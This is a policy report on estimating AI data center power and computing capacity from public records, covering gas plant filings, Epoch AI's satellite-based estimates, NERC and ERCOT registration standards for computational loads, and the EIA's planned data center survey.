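Pipeline contracts can reveal a planned gas plant earlier than gas flows can. A company planning a 247 MW plant might reserve 60,000 dekatherms a day on a pipeline before it has finished installing the turbines, and that quantity would appear on the pipeline's customer list once the contract took effect. However, the customer listed could be a gas trading company that resells the gas to the plant under a contract that is normally private. A state-regulated distributor may have to file a special contract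 with its utility commission, though the price and quantity are often redacted.

### Backup generators and EIA filings

Air permits for diesel backup generators can help an overseer estimate the size of a grid-powered site, because they typically list the number and rating of the engines. A site with 40 generators of 2.5 MW each has 100 MW of backup capacity. If one in five is a spare, the generators are meant to carry about 80 MW. This method would underestimate an AI site that backs up only its cooling and storage and lets training stop during an outage.

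Backup generators seldom add much to the computing a site can do. Federal rules limit an emergency engine to about 100 hours a year of testing and maintenance, but set no time limit during a real emergency. Running all 40 engines for 100 hours would produce 10 GWh, about 7% of the energy for 10^26 operations in the starting case. The Memphis turbines could produce 10 GWh in less than two days, so it matters whether a permit restricts a "backup" source to emergencies.

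The EIA collects information about generators on two other forms. Form EIA-860 covers power plants with at least 1 MW of capacity and lists each generator's location, owner, capacity, fuel and start date. Form EIA-923 records the fuel each plant burned and the electricity it generated. Both produce public data for individual plants, so they could show how much electricity a turbine generated as well as how much it could generate.

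The forms apply to plants on sites connected to the electric grid, so a plant that supplies a data center through private lines and has no grid connection may not have to report. Many smaller plants also report their generation only once a year, so a temporary turbine could power a training run and be removed before its figures appeared.

### The Socrates plants in Ohio

Williams, a gas pipeline company, planned two 200 MW gas plants in New Albany, Ohio, to supply a Meta data center, a project it called Socrates. Ohio requires a certificate from its Power Siting Board for a power plant of 50 MW or more, so Williams had to describe the plants' equipment, location and gas connection in a public case before building them. This was slower than xAI's approach in Southaven, where the company started installing turbines a week after its first email to the regulator.

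Because a separate company, Williams, owns the plant, its statements to investors are another source of data. Williams said in 2025 that it expected to spend about $1.6 billion on the project and had a ten-year contract to sell the power at a mainly fixed price. An xAI subsidiary owns the Southaven plant, so no outside power company has to explain a power contract to its shareholders.

At a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh, the two Ohio plants would burn about 96,000 dekatherms of gas a day at full power. An analyst can find the location of the gas connection in the siting case. If that point is on an interstate pipeline and serves only these plants, its posted schedule would show how close they come to that figure.

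## Epoch AI: estimating a site's power and computing capacity from public records

Epoch AI publishes estimates of the power and computing capacity of about a hundred AI data centers. Its database is the most complete public attempt to combine satellite images with permits and company statements. Environmental groups did similar work when they studied xAI's turbines from the air, but only for a single dispute.

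Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the project in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. A year later Epoch AI covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, meaning power for servers, storage and networking. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 GW.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the sites in its database held about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Epoch AI derives the world total from its own estimates of chip sales, so an error in those estimates would also change the percentage. In September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites with 44% of world capacity. Adding 13 sites raised the share by only two percentage points, presumably because capacity elsewhere also grew.

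Business Insider has made a broader map of data centers from backup generator permits alone. Its reporters filed public-records requests for the permits, according to Site Selection's *Investor Watch* (2025).

### From a news report to a chip count

Epoch AI finds most sites through news, company announcements, social media and other databases. When its researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for newly cleared land and found buildings that looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. To tell a data center from a warehouse, they look for cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and a nearby substation.

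Epoch AI then searches local permit databases. Besides generator details, air permit applications often include blueprints, an address and the owner's name. The largest AI sites increasingly have backup power for only part of their load, so Epoch AI checks generator capacity against other evidence.

Cooling equipment provides a second estimate, because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

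IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak overhead factor

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. The peak overhead factor defaults to 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

Researchers date the stages of construction from satellite images. They use free, low-resolution images for land clearing and roofs, and buy sharper ones for the equipment. They often estimate the opening date with a rule of thumb. For two buildings at an Amazon campus in Indiana, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) initially estimated that each would open five months after its roof was complete, then added four months because the equipment around the buildings looked unfinished.

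The last step is to estimate how many chips the site has. If a company has disclosed the number, Epoch AI multiplies it by the server power per chip and by 1.14 for other IT equipment, which gives a more reliable power figure than one based on cooling. Companies usually don't disclose the number, so Epoch AI works backward from power to chips, assuming the site contains the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. It expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

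That assumption about the chips can matter more than the power estimate. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives every building at a Nebraska site the same 79 MW of IT power, but very different amounts of computing:

| Building | Estimated opening | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
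| 4 | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Building 5 would have ten times the computing capacity of Building 1 with the same power.

### Stargate Abilene

The OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the whole campus was running by November 2026, with 824 MW of IT power and about a million H100-equivalents. At 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, the campus would perform 10^26 operations in about 34 hours.

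| Source | What it contributed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Dates of land clearing and roofs; chillers, turbines and substations | Whether the servers were installed |
| Air permit application | Blueprints for the first two buildings | The other six buildings |
| State construction filings | Due dates for interior work | Whether the builders met them |
| Profile by Mortenson, a contractor | Details of the substations | How much power the site drew |
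| Crusoe's statements | About 50,000 chips and 103 MW of IT power per building | When all but the first buildings would open |
| Oracle's statements | Capacity delivered so far | How heavily OpenAI used it |

Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from reported capacity and others from its cooling and chip models. It settled on 147 MW.

The opening dates were harder to establish. Crusoe announced that the first phase, Buildings 1 and 2, was live on September 30, 2025. An image from four days earlier showed cars neatly parked at Building 1 but trucks and construction equipment still at Building 2, so Epoch AI counted only Building 1 as live. It dated Building 2's opening to December 24, the due date in a state filing, and an image from mid-January showed the building finished.

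Epoch AI says a 200 MW substation was enough for both buildings, but at 147 MW each they would need 294 MW at full capacity. The gas turbines next door may have supplied the rest, or the substation's 2024 expansion may have raised its capacity above 200 MW.

Epoch AI's biggest error at Abilene was about timing. On April 17, 2026, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated the running capacity at 0.6 GW, with four buildings open. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI took this to mean IT power, equivalent to about 0.3 GW in total, and halved its estimate. The images accurately showed that Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from the outside in March, but few cars were parked there.

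The revised date may still have been slightly early. Epoch AI now has Buildings 3 and 4 opening in late May, which would put half the campus in operation, but in June Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call* said the company had delivered 42%. By September, Epoch AI's timeline had probably fallen behind. Its entry for late July still showed half the campus running, and on September 10 Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW.

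Oracle's chip deliveries closely match the estimated total. Oracle had sent more than 96,000 chips to Abilene by December 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure*. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's chief executives, as saying that 131,000 followed in the quarter to August 2026. That was 1.9 times the previous quarter's deliveries, which were therefore about 69,000. The three figures add up to 296,000, excluding any chips delivered over the winter. Epoch AI's count of roughly 50,400 chips per building gives 302,400 for six buildings.

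This is good evidence about the campus but not about the satellite method, because Epoch AI already had Crusoe's figures for the chips and power in each building.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that about 80% of its IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW, and the true value should fall outside it for about one site in five. Adding up estimates for many sites would cancel some of the errors, but not those from shared assumptions such as the overhead factors.

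The cooling model was very accurate in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity. At one building at Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave a water flow that converts to about 212 MW. Yet the database lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building there. Either the towers have a lot of spare capacity or Epoch AI gave more weight to other evidence. In both cases, an accurate cooling figure was not enough to estimate computing capacity accurately.

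In other cases, Epoch AI compared the model's results with less direct evidence, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. The results were between 77% and 118% of those reference values. The model is probably less accurate on new sites, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction.

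The model also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling. For New Carlisle, the Indiana campus that Anthropic uses, Epoch AI relied instead on roofs, generators, air permits and a statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 chips were running.

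SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing provided a check on Epoch AI's cooling-based power estimates for xAI's second Memphis site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counted 121 chillers in September 2025, enough to cool about 200 MW, and the filing put the first group of chips at about 210 MW of server power. For June 2026, the cooling-based estimate was about 850 MW of IT power, 10% below the 946 MW that Epoch AI calculated from the filing. Epoch AI used the filing to build its published timeline, so neither comparison was a blind test.

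The filing also supports Epoch AI against Elon Musk's announcement that the site had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI's image showed cooling for only 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. SpaceX's figures for the first two groups of chips total 430 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images for this kind of independent verification, though its author had worked on Epoch AI's project.

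All of these checks compare the estimates with permits or company statements about capacity, not with meter readings. Indiana Michigan Power's *I&M Fact Sheet* (2026) lists Amazon among the utility's largest customers, which helps confirm who supplies New Carlisle but doesn't show how much power the site draws.

### What the database can miss

Plans change even after construction begins. Epoch AI projects that Fairwater in Wisconsin will be the largest site it tracks, at 2,263 MW in 2028, but Microsoft paused work on the second phase in January 2025. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and then withdrew, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. Someone who correctly forecast the construction there could still have misidentified the user.

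Epoch AI says a site's average power consumption is typically 60 to 80% of its running capacity, so two sites of the same size could use quite different amounts of energy in a month.

The database is less complete on users than on buildings. In a version with 96 sites, Epoch AI named a chip owner for 90% and a user for 74%, marking each name as confident, likely or speculative. In August, it listed Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of Colossus 2, but satellite images cannot show how they divided the chips. Tenants can also change without any construction. In one quarter, contracts with 59 customers for 35,000 chips came up for renewal across Oracle's data centers, and Oracle resold most of the chips customers gave up.

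Epoch AI generally includes a US site only if it will have at least 100 MW of IT power when complete, and smaller sites are harder for it to identify. A 50 MW site can reach California's threshold within months.

The threshold is lower abroad, but there is often less evidence. In China, substations are often inside buildings, which removes one of the three visual clues. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used parked cars, water vapor and the colored marks that moving fans leave in satellite images to judge whether buildings in Inner Mongolia were operating. For a building due in 2028, it reduced the reported chip capacity to match the area's reported rack occupancy of about 76%. At a leased campus in the same region, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) could conclude only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

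The images and permits do not show what the chips compute. The public knows that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene because Magouyrk said so on an earnings call. Magouyrk did not say how many of the chips OpenAI used or for how long, which an overseer would need to know to estimate the number of operations used in training.

### The most useful missing record

A year of readings from a site's revenue meter would reduce the error in Epoch AI's power estimates more than any other single utility record. An interconnection agreement would mainly improve forecasts of the site's eventual size, which permits already help predict. Faster instruments would do little to improve the estimate of total power.

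Suppose the readings at Abilene, with the output of the on-site turbines added, peaked at 1,100 MW. With an overhead factor between 1.2 and 1.45, the IT equipment would be using 759 to 917 MW. Epoch AI's usual margin, a factor of 1.4 in either direction, gives a much wider range around its 824 MW estimate, from 589 to 1,154 MW.

The readings could also have corrected the April error before Oracle's post did, because four buildings at full capacity would need about 588 MW and two about 294 MW. ERCOT already has each large site's peak demand but keeps it confidential.

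## NERC and ERCOT: registration and telemetry rules for large computing loads

ERCOT has regular power readings from large data centers because Texas rules require them. In most other places, what a data center must report depends on its utility. Many utilities told NERC in 2025 that they had limited disturbance records and no direct contact with the sites. In November 2026, NERC submitted proposed requirements to FERC that would apply to the data centers themselves.

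### Why NERC's register left data centers out

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, authorizes mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power system. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) describes that system as the facilities needed to run an interconnected transmission network, plus the generation needed to keep it reliable.

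FERC's regulation requires "each user, owner and operator" of the bulk-power system to register (quoted in Henry and Quigley 2026, *Texas RE Update*). A data center that takes power from a high-voltage line is a user in the ordinary sense, so NERC could include data centers without a new act of Congress. Because the regulation excludes only Alaska and Hawaii, it applies in ERCOT's territory, where FERC otherwise has little role and a regional body called Texas RE enforces NERC's standards.

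The regulation leaves the details to NERC's rules, which sort companies by function. The rules have categories for transmission owners, generator operators and several kinds of grid manager, but none for large customers. Some data center companies may already belong on the register under an existing category. A "distribution provider" runs the wires between the transmission system and the end customer, which could describe a landlord that carries power from its own substation to its tenants. A company with large turbines on its site might count as a generator owner. Henry and Quigley advise applying these existing categories to large loads until the new one is in place.

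### From 20 MW to 50 MW

NERC's first draft, posted on April 1, 2026, proposed one new category, the Computational Load Entity, for sites of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kV or more and have at least 1 MW of computing equipment. The size and voltage thresholds may come from the nearly identical ones NERC already used to register smaller wind, solar and battery plants.

On July 16, FERC ordered NERC to submit reliability standards for computational loads (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). It acted under section 215(d)(5), which lets it require a standard on a specific matter. NERC had promised in March to file by the end of the year, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". It set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the first standards, said it expected the registration criteria by the same date, and asked for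 a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027.

Six days after the order, data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid in the largest such event so far. *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), a guide to the proposal by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes an August 13 letter from NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, to the industry's chief executives. Robb urged them to pass the standards on the first ballot, citing an event of more than 3 GW in PJM.

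In the second draft, released on August 19, NERC (2026) replaced the single category with two, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator, and raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV. NERC had been leaning toward two categories since at least early July, according to PJM's *Project 2026-02 Computational Load* (2026).

In its notice, NERC attributes the revisions to comments on the April draft but doesn't give a reason for each change. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) uses NERC's alerts and a commercial database to put total US data center load at 79,502 MW by the end of 2027. A threshold of 50 MW and 100 kV would cover 68,228 MW of this, or 86%, while 75 MW would cover 80%. The wider coverage is a reason to prefer 50 MW to the 75 MW that ERCOT uses, but it doesn't explain the increase from 20 MW. The drafters may have decided that many small sites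 would add too little load to justify the work of registering them. The new voltage is easier to explain, since 100 kV is the usual lower limit for transmission lines under NERC's standards.

The higher threshold is a loss for AI oversight because it leaves out about 11,300 MW of data centers. In the earlier starting case, which assumes H100-class chips, a 50 MW site needs about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations and a 20 MW site needs about 289 days. With newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic, a site just under 50 MW could do it in a little over three weeks.

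Splitting a campus on paper probably wouldn't avoid registration. The definition covers "one or more buildings" at a single location and counts power from every point of connection. It is unclear how the definition applies when two companies put 45 MW each on neighboring lots.

The standards had passed their final ballot by October 15 (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). The thresholds were still 50 MW and 100 kV at that point (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, Patel reported on December 2. The proposal needs FERC's approval to take effect, which Brinckman had estimated for the first quarter of 2027. Until FERC approves the criteria, no data center has to register under the new categories.

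### What the three standards would collect

*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarizes the August drafts for ERCOT's large load working group. The drafters may have changed some details before the final ballot.

| Standard | What the site provides | Who gets it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLO-001, connection and models | Electrical models, protection settings, share of computing equipment, expected use or behavior | Grid planners | At least every 13 months, and after certain changes |
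| CLO-002, operating data | Whatever the control room's written specification lists | Transmission operators, balancing authorities, reliability coordinators | As the specification requires |
| CLO-003, protection and recording | Circuit breaker logs, fault recordings and disturbance recordings | Probably NERC, its regional bodies and reliability coordinators | On request |

CLO-001 covers a data center from application to operation. Utilities write connection requirements specifically for computing loads, and planners study how each new site would affect the grid in normal operation, during short circuits and in the seconds after a disturbance. The owner must cooperate with these studies and, once the site is built, document that the models match the equipment in service. This would help with a problem from ERCOT's Batch Zero, where ERCOT found few of the developers' models acceptable on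 first review.

Filing an extra update does not restart the owner's 13-month period. The owner must file one when commissioning changes the model or when the site undergoes a "qualified change". Each planning coordinator defines that term for its own area and must publish the definition.

Two items in CLO-001 would be new and useful to someone estimating a site's computing capacity. The first is the amount or percentage of computing equipment. Epoch AI has to assume an overhead factor of 1.2 or 1.4 for most sites, so a site drawing 100 MW could have either 83 or 71 MW for computing. A figure from the owner would replace that assumption.

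The other is the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of the equipment. Planners want this because training, inference and cryptocurrency mining strain the grid in different ways. But because of the word "or", a planner might accept a description of behavior alone, and an owner could then report how fast its load rises and falls without mentioning AI training.

CLO-002 lets each control room decide which measurements the data center's owner and operator must supply for next-day planning and real-time monitoring, so there is no common list. The measurements would almost certainly include the site's power demand, because a control room can't balance supply and demand without it. The standard also requires a working line of communication between the control room and the data center's operator, and training so that staff can take spoken instructions. Owners would have to follow the grid operator's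 instructions, such as an order to reduce demand.

CLO-003 would require recorders on the high-voltage side of the main transformer that supplies a site, where many sites lack them. The transformer's owner, whether the data center or a utility, would have to record all three phases. One kind of recording would capture the detailed shape of a fault, and another would capture the slower changes during a disturbance. The second kind is close to synchrophasor data and normally runs continuously, so it could capture the power swings of a training run. The draft includes technical specifications for both and requires all clocks to be synchronized. Synchronization would be useful because the times in Dominion's and PJM's records of the July 2026 event differed by almost a minute.

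Meier tells companies to prepare for implementation beginning in 2027. The dates may differ between standards, because NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) lists a separate implementation plan for each. CLO-003 could well come into force last, because installing recorders takes longer than filling in a form.

### The May 2026 alert

The draft standards leave most details to planners. The voluntary recommendations in NERC's May 4 Level 3 alert give a better idea of what planners may ask for.

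Besides the site's use and its share of computing equipment, the alert tells planners to collect:

- the highest and lowest demand expected in each season, with a schedule for any expansion
- the fastest rate at which demand can rise or fall, in megawatts per minute
- the conditions under which the site switches to its own generators

The alert also asks utilities to test a new site at full load and at no load, where possible, with the computers installed and operating. This may be the alert's most useful item for estimating capacity, because a full-load test would measure how much power the installed equipment can draw, which ordinary meter readings may never show. The result would go out of date when the owner added or replaced servers, unless the utility repeated the test.

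### ERCOT's rules

Texas acted earlier, through its state utility commission, which approved ERCOT's 75 MW threshold for large loads on May 15, 2025, about a month before Senate Bill 6 put the same figure into law. ERCOT's definition applies to steel mills as well as data centers and has no voltage limit. NPRR1234, the rule change that introduced the definition, also set modeling standards for loads of 25 MW or more, so ERCOT has some information on sites too small for the main process.

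ERCOT already receives telemetry on large computing sites at least every ten seconds, but it deals with most of them through their utilities. NERC registration would make each site's owner and operator directly responsible for providing data, and NERC or FERC could penalize them for failing to do so.

The Texas system is weaker on recorders than on telemetry. In the 2025 comparison by Zahedi and colleagues, ERCOT was among those that did not explicitly require permanent power-quality monitoring. CLO-003 would probably add more in Texas than CLO-002, since ERCOT already has the telemetry.

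ERCOT is ahead on rules for ride-through, which require loads to stay connected during grid disturbances. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026) says that large computing loads have tripped during voltage disturbances many times since October 2022. ERCOT responded with a rule called NOGRR282, which defines the voltage and frequency disturbances that these loads must withstand. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* says that ERCOT and its stakeholders recently adopted these measures. A companion proposal, PGRR144, would require every large load to submit models of how it behaves during a disturbance, in the software formats that ERCOT's engineers use.

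The three CLO standards contain no ride-through requirement. NERC's working group wants to add one in the next round, and has recommended ERCOT's voltage limits, with modifications, as a national baseline. Without waiting for this, PJM asked FERC on November 16 to approve its own rules for keeping computing loads connected, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026).

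Another standard planned for the next round would probably produce more information for an overseer. It would require data centers to report unexpected disconnections, investigate the cause and plan a fix, so NERC would no longer depend on informal conversations with their owners. Meier warns that the start of this work is uncertain because NERC is changing its process for writing standards.

### MISO's two definitions

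MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and part of the South, has proposed a third approach. It would define a large load as one above 50 MW, and a computational load as a large load with at least 25 MW of demand from computing equipment. The separate definitions would let MISO apply some requirements specifically to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*).

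The table compares the four sets of limits. The last column shows how long a site at the lower limit would take to perform 10^26 operations in the starting case. MISO's figure is based on exactly 25 MW of computing equipment.

| Rule | Size | Test for computing | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, April draft | 20 MW at 60 kV | At least 1 MW of computing equipment | 289 |
| NERC, August draft | 50 MW at 100 kV | Site "primarily" contains computing equipment | 116 |
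| ERCOT | 75 MW at any voltage | None | 77 |
| MISO proposal | Above 50 MW | At least 25 MW of computing equipment | 185 |

MISO's test is the easiest to check because it depends on a number. MISO would treat a 60 MW factory that uses 26 MW for servers as a computational load. Under NERC's wording the factory probably would not count, since servers are not the main part of the site. NERC's April test had the opposite weakness of being too broad, and could have covered a 30 MW factory with a modest server room.

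The difference hardly matters for an ordinary data center. Most of its power goes to computing, so a site above 50 MW would normally have more than 25 MW of servers and meet both definitions. A 45 MW data center with 36 MW of servers would meet neither.

### Objections to the rules

Registration would make data center companies, which are used to being customers, regulated entities. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, written about the April draft, warns them of compliance burdens and a substantial risk of enforcement by FERC. A company that sends its utility a late or incorrect model today faces, at worst, a contract dispute or a delayed connection, but the same mistake could violate federal law under a mandatory standard.

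The August draft answers part of this objection. Fewer sites have to register, and NERC has an exception process for disputed cases. The drafters also took much of the language from standards that power companies already follow. They changed two older standards so that the same act by a data center could not violate both an old rule and a new one, which Brinckman calls avoiding "double jeopardy". None of this helps a company that would have to set up its first NERC compliance department.

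Another complaint is that the schedule is too fast. Ampyx Cyber accepts that protection settings caused the Virginia event, but points out that the schedule assumes NERC can draft, ballot and file an answer within four months. Anyone who wanted to vote had to join the ballot pool by September 3, 15 days after NERC posted the August draft. A data center developer new to NERC could easily have missed the deadline, though experienced power companies would have known about it.

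FERC responds that the risk is urgent and that NERC can write the standards in phases. The first phase contains mainly processes and data requirements and leaves out technical limits that engineers are still debating. This is a reasonable compromise for grid reliability. It also means that the information duties come before any rule that would force a data center to change its equipment.

The DATA Act of 2026, a Senate bill, would exempt from federal regulation power systems that are fully isolated from the grid. Texas RE (2026) expected data center developers to support less oversight and utilities to oppose the bill, partly because they would lose revenue if customers left the grid. The bill would have little effect on the CLO standards, which already cover only sites connected to the bulk power system. But it would make it harder for FERC to extend those standards to a campus that runs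 entirely on its own turbines.

### How much an AI regulator could use

If FERC approves the proposal, NERC and its regional bodies would know which companies own and operate most of the country's large data centers. Some of this information would probably be public, because NERC already publishes its register of companies and their functions. The register does not list individual facilities, so a cloud company with ten campuses in one region might appear only once. An overseer would need the files behind the register to match the company to its sites.

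Even a complete list of registered entities would often leave out the AI developer, because the duty to register falls on whoever owns and maintains the site and whoever operates it. At OpenAI's Abilene campus, that probably means some combination of Crusoe, Oracle and their affiliates, so OpenAI could train a model there without registering.

A regulator could use the question about expected use to sort the list roughly, removing cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud sites to leave fewer places to check for large training runs. However, the answer is a forecast for engineers and doesn't record what the chips did. In the starting case, a 100 MW site could complete six runs of 10^26 operations one after another between two updates. An operator could also move chips from inference to training between updates, and whether it had to report this would depend on how the planning coordinator defined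 a qualified change.

The power data would be more reliable, since they come from instruments. With control-room readings and computing equipment's share of the load, an analyst could track the energy available for computing at each registered site and rule out any site that used too little for a large training run. But different organizations would hold the records. Planners would have the models and the stated use, control rooms would have the live readings, and the transformer's owner would have the recordings.

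None of these organizations would have a reason to combine the data to look for AI training. NERC's rules protect confidential information, and the draft standards give an AI regulator no right of access. FERC could ask NERC for much of the material, but its request under section 215 would concern grid reliability. A site that rode through every disturbance, sent its data on time and followed its operator's instructions would comply fully, regardless of what model it was training.

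## The Energy Information Administration's data center survey

The EIA collects data for statistics, whereas NERC would collect it under its standards to keep the grid reliable. Since the 1970s, the EIA has had the authority to require answers from large energy users. It first tried to use that authority on computing sites in early 2024, with a survey of cryptocurrency miners. The survey ended five weeks after it was approved, and the EIA had to destroy the responses.

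### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

Cryptocurrency mines, like AI data centers, run large numbers of specialised chips around the clock, and in 2024 nobody had a reliable figure for the mines' electricity use. Form EIA-862 required commercial miners to report their sites' locations, electricity use and suppliers every month for six months. Miners also had to report on their machines and hash rate, which is the number of guesses the machines make each second. Hash rate directly measures a mine's computing, and utility records don't include such a measure.

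A federal agency must normally hold two rounds of public comment before it can send out a mandatory survey. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, it first publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days. It then submits the survey to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that approves federal forms, and the public gets at least 30 more days to comment. OMB gives each approved form a control number, and an agency can't penalize anyone for ignoring a form that lacks a valid one.

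In an emergency, OMB can approve a survey for up to 180 days without waiting for comments. The requesting agency must show, for example, that the normal procedure is reasonably likely to cause public harm or that something unanticipated has happened. The EIA argued that a rise in the price of Bitcoin was encouraging more mining just as cold weather strained the grid. OMB approved the survey on January 26, 2024.

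Riot Platforms, a Bitcoin mining company with large sites in Texas, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued in federal court in Waco on February 22. The next day Judge Alan Albright issued a temporary restraining order, which stopped the EIA from requiring answers or sharing those it already had. He found that the plaintiffs would probably win, because the facts the EIA gave fell far short of showing an emergency. In a settlement on March 1, the EIA dropped the survey, agreed to destroy everything it had received and promised to start again with an ordinary 60-day notice.

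The survey of miners failed at the emergency approval, which had let the EIA skip public comment. The court did not rule that the EIA lacked the power to question them. The case is therefore a poor argument against a mandatory data center survey that goes through both rounds of comment.

### From pilots to Form EIA-872

The EIA has chosen a slower process for data centers. On March 25, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies, which used web surveys in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The agency asked each of the 196 companies it had identified with data centers in those areas to report on at least one site. A company with several sites could omit most of them, so the pilots could not produce a reliable total for any region.

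The pilots were voluntary because the EIA ran them under a general approval from OMB for testing survey questions. In an April 9 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) called them a necessary step toward a nationwide mandatory survey. It planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both by the end of September. The pilot questions covered:

- annual electricity consumption and on-site generation
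- the type of data center, its floor area and its year of construction
- cooling systems
- server metrics and power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses

Each respondent received only some of these questions. Power usage effectiveness is essentially the overhead factor used in the earlier estimates. Combining it with annual electricity use and on-site generation would give a much better estimate of the energy available for computing than a utility bill alone.

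The EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on November 27, 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey would cover every US data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW. The EIA expects about 1,400 respondents to file once a year and spend 12,200 hours on the form in total, or nearly nine hours each. It is taking comments until January 26, 2027.

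| | 2024 mining survey | 2026 pilots | Form EIA-872 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Commercial cryptocurrency miners | 196 companies in three regions | Data centers of 1 MW or more nationwide |
| Approval | Emergency, before any public comment | General approval for tests | Two rounds of comment, then OMB |
| Must companies answer? | Yes | No | Not stated; the EIA planned a mandatory survey |
| Questions about computing | Machines and hash rate | Server metrics | Not yet listed |

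The notice does not specify whether companies must answer. The April letter suggests that the EIA will make the survey mandatory, but companies are not yet required to answer it. The notice describes the questions only as covering "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics", which could include on-site generation and servers. The EIA will probably ask about both because it did so in the pilots.

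AI workloads are less likely to appear, since the EIA did not list them among the pilot topics in its letter. Its question about the type of data center might separate AI sites from ordinary cloud sites, or it might only separate buildings a company uses itself from those it rents to others.

The 1 MW threshold is low enough for overseeing AI training. Under the earlier starting assumptions, a site with 1 MW of computing equipment would need nearly 13 years to perform 10^26 operations with H100-class chips, and about two and a half years with newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic. A complete survey would therefore include every site that could train a frontier model by itself within a year, unlike rules with thresholds of 50 or 75 MW. Splitting a campus into small buildings wouldn't exempt it if they shared power and cooling, because 商傳媒 reports that such a campus counts as a reporting facility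 under the EIA's definition.

The EIA used the same two-step procedure for its new annual manufacturing survey. It opened a 60-day comment period with *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes* and published a second notice on May 5 (EIA, 2026). If the EIA sent the data center form to OMB as soon as comments closed in January 2027, OMB could not approve it before about the end of February. The first survey would ask about 2026, so the EIA would receive data on a training run that finished in January 2026 more than a year later, as part of a site's annual total.

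### The power to demand answers

The EIA's authority comes from section 13 of the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, under which anyone who owns or operates a facility engaged in "major energy consumption" must provide the information the agency requires. The EIA can send questionnaires, issue subpoenas, inspect premises and copy energy records. Companies that refuse can face civil penalties, and willful violations can be crimes. In 2024 the EIA warned cryptocurrency miners of penalties of more than $10,000 a day.

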